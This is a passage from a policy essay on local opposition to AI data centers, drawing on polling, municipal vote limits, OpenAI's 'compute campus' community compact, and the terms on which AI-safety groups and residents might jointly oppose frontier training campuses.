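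Change Research tested the connection more directly by describing data centers to some people as powering technologies such as AI, and to others as facilities that store information and process data. Nationally, opposition was 55 percent when the question mentioned AI and 51 percent when it didn't. Opposition to construction in people's own area was 65 percent with either description. Mentioning AI may have made little difference because most people already knew what the new data centers were for.

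Another explanation for the failure of persuasion is that people don't trust whoever is doing the persuading. The think tank Third Way ran an online focus group of 100 swing voters in June. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports that most were open to data centers if their communities really got the promised benefits. They mostly didn't believe the companies, and thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wasn't being truthful when he testified to Congress. People may care a great deal about water and still not believe a company's figures on it.

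The Rainey Center, a policy organization, says the opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts". That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that people who have heard more about data centers are more negative, although people living near a controversial project would naturally hear more.

None of these polls had separate questions about training and inference. A pollster could test the distinction cheaply by describing the same one-gigawatt campus to half the sample as a place to train new AI models and to the other half as a place to run existing ones. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,400 people in each half, and the Virginia survey in June was large enough.

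The distinction would probably matter little to local opponents, since most of their complaints don't depend on what the chips are doing. People who object to AI because it takes jobs or spies on them have more reason to oppose inference, which is how employers and police use AI. Only people who mainly fear future models would want to stop training but allow other data centers, and few people volunteer that reason.

 

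### What organized opponents ask for

A surveyor or a utility could check most of the limits that voters approved in November. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a project on one former factory site needs a vote if it costs more than $450 million. Perry, Ohio, requires financial guarantees from developers of hyperscale data centers that want certain tax breaks. None of the measures that Bonatesta describes mentions training or inference.

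Exemptions for small data centers are common, but their size limits are far too low for a targeted campaign. The 100-megawatt inference site would need a public vote in Grove City and would be illegal in the four Ohio communities that ban anything above 25 megawatts. A rule aimed at frontier developers could start at 300 megawatts. Adopting it would require supporters of the lower limits to give up most of what they had won.

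Local opponents might find it easier to accept an exemption based on whom a data center serves. New York's order already exempts facilities that mainly serve hospitals, universities or factories, and few people want to be seen opposing a hospital. An exemption for inference would be much harder for them to accept, because it would also cover AI companies' chatbots.

Many organizers were also working on these issues long before AI-safety groups took an interest in data centers. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the November results to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers and to anger over pollution and utility costs. A newcomer who asked these organizers to concentrate on a dozen campuses would be asking them to drop the neighborhoods they started with.

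Some opponents care what the computers are used for. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* reports that Sharmin Hossain, at a rally in Philadelphia in August, listed climate change, water, electricity bills and surveillance among her reasons, including the spread of Flock cameras, which read license plates. Surveillance systems run on stored data and trained models, so a campaign that exempted cloud and inference sites would leave out the buildings she has most reason to oppose.

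### How companies answer

OpenAI responded to the November votes within two days. *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, published on November 5, announced a National Community Compact and proposed policies for what the company now calls "compute campuses". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that data centers had come to stand for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control of their future.

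OpenAI's compact includes much of what local opponents ask for. The company promises to pay for the electricity and infrastructure its sites need, commission independent noise studies, and report water and electricity use, according to *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026). OpenAI also says it won't make officials sign nondisclosure agreements before talking to them, with exceptions for security and trade secrets. *The Data Center Industry’s PR Blitz Is Backfiring* (Inside Climate News) reports that developers often demand such agreements.

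OpenAI could keep every one of these promises at a campus that only trains frontier models. Residents also can't tell from the new name what happens inside. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) describes the company's Abilene campus as both training and serving frontier systems.

OpenAI's promise to give residents a say in construction covers only future sites that it owns and operates, but the company rents much of its capacity. In Pike County, for example, the developer SB Energy will own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI has promised to negotiate a separate Ohio compact there and publish a yearly report on hiring, community investment, water and energy.

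OpenAI has also committed $80 million beyond its taxes in Effingham County, Georgia, including $4.8 million for free school meals for the county's 14,000 students. Its *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* promises an annual public audit by an independent firm. An AI-safety group could ask for the same arrangement with model testing added. If OpenAI refused, it would at least have to explain why it accepts outside scrutiny of school meals but not of frontier models.

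Money will probably win over some opponents. The Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate it would take to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would cost about $240 million in a median-sized county, or around 1 percent of the cost of a $20 billion campus. But 22 percent wanted more than $1 million, which is effectively a refusal, and people who name a price in a survey may not accept it from a company they distrust.

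Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, doubts that the new name will help. He told Fortune that residents would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their bills. Steinhauser campaigns for AI safeguards, yet he described the residents' objection without mentioning AI.

### The terms of an alliance

Local groups and AI-safety groups each have something the other needs. Courts usually hear zoning challenges only from people a project directly affects, and council members listen to their own voters. An AI-safety group based in Washington or San Francisco has neither legal standing nor local votes, but it may be able to pay for lawyers, find engineers to check a permit application, and interest the national press.

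Both sides also want companies to disclose more. Residents want to know how much water and power a campus will use, and AI-safety groups want to know who will use the campus and for what. They could demand all of this together, even if they disagree about which answer would worry them most. Both might also support community benefits agreements, since the Rainey Center found that 66 percent of voters would require one before construction.

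The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* comes closest to testing a bargain between the two sides. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. With no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted to keep a data center out of their community and 21 percent would allow it. With safety guardrails, 38 percent opposed it and 47 percent supported it.

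A drop of 19 points is large, but the comparison makes the guardrails look more effective than they are. Telling people that a facility has no rules makes it sound reckless, and almost any safeguard might have made it more acceptable. A fairer test would have offered some respondents a guarantee on electricity bills instead of the guardrails. The result also supports attaching conditions to a campus rather than blocking it, because the guardrails made people more willing to let it go ahead.

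The hardest part of the bargain between residents and an AI-safety group is deciding when to stop opposing a campus. Suppose a developer offers to replace its gas turbines with cleaner power and pay the county $50 million. Residents may reasonably accept, and the campus will train models on schedule. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) found that how a data center is powered is key to how voters see it, so such an offer could end much of the opposition. If the developer instead offered outside testing of its models, the AI-safety group might withdraw while the neighbors still had the turbines.

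The two sides would also disagree about displacement. If the campus moves to the next state, the residents have won, but the AI-safety group has only delayed it. Voters seem fairly comfortable with displacement. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48 percent would put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas, and 28 percent would rather make it easier to build at home. But many people worried about advanced AI would consider moving a training campus abroad worse than leaving it where it was.

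A targeted campaign could lose its local allies even after a victory. Suppose an AI-safety group and suburban residents stop a gigawatt campus together, and six months later the residents ask for help opposing a 100-megawatt inference site in their suburb. The AI-safety group has promised not to oppose such sites. If it tells the residents about this promise only when they ask for help, they will feel used. If it testifies that the new site is harmless, they will probably never work with it again.

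The group can reduce this risk by telling residents at the start which projects it will and won't help with, and by taking no position on the ones it won't. It should be equally open about its reasons for opposing the campus. Masley thinks AI-safety people can build good relationships with data center opponents by treating them as intelligent friends and being plain about any disagreements. A group that followed his advice could not repeat a false claim about water, even if the claim was helping to win the hearing.

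Groups can work together against a campus without sharing broader goals. In Third Way's focus group, liberal participants watched the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson argue with an investor about a data center in Utah. They overwhelmingly sided with Carlson, though some said they rarely agreed with his politics. An AI-safety group could pay for the air-quality expert when an environmental group challenges a campus's air permit, even if the environmental group doesn't believe in superintelligence and the AI-safety group doesn't oppose the next cloud facility.

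This kind of cooperation would work best against a campus like the remote one, where electricity customers and people downwind have their own reasons to object. In the poor county that gets most of its revenue from the campus, AI-safety groups might find hardly anyone to join. They would have to appeal to the state over the county's objections, as outsiders asking the county to give up its largest taxpayer.
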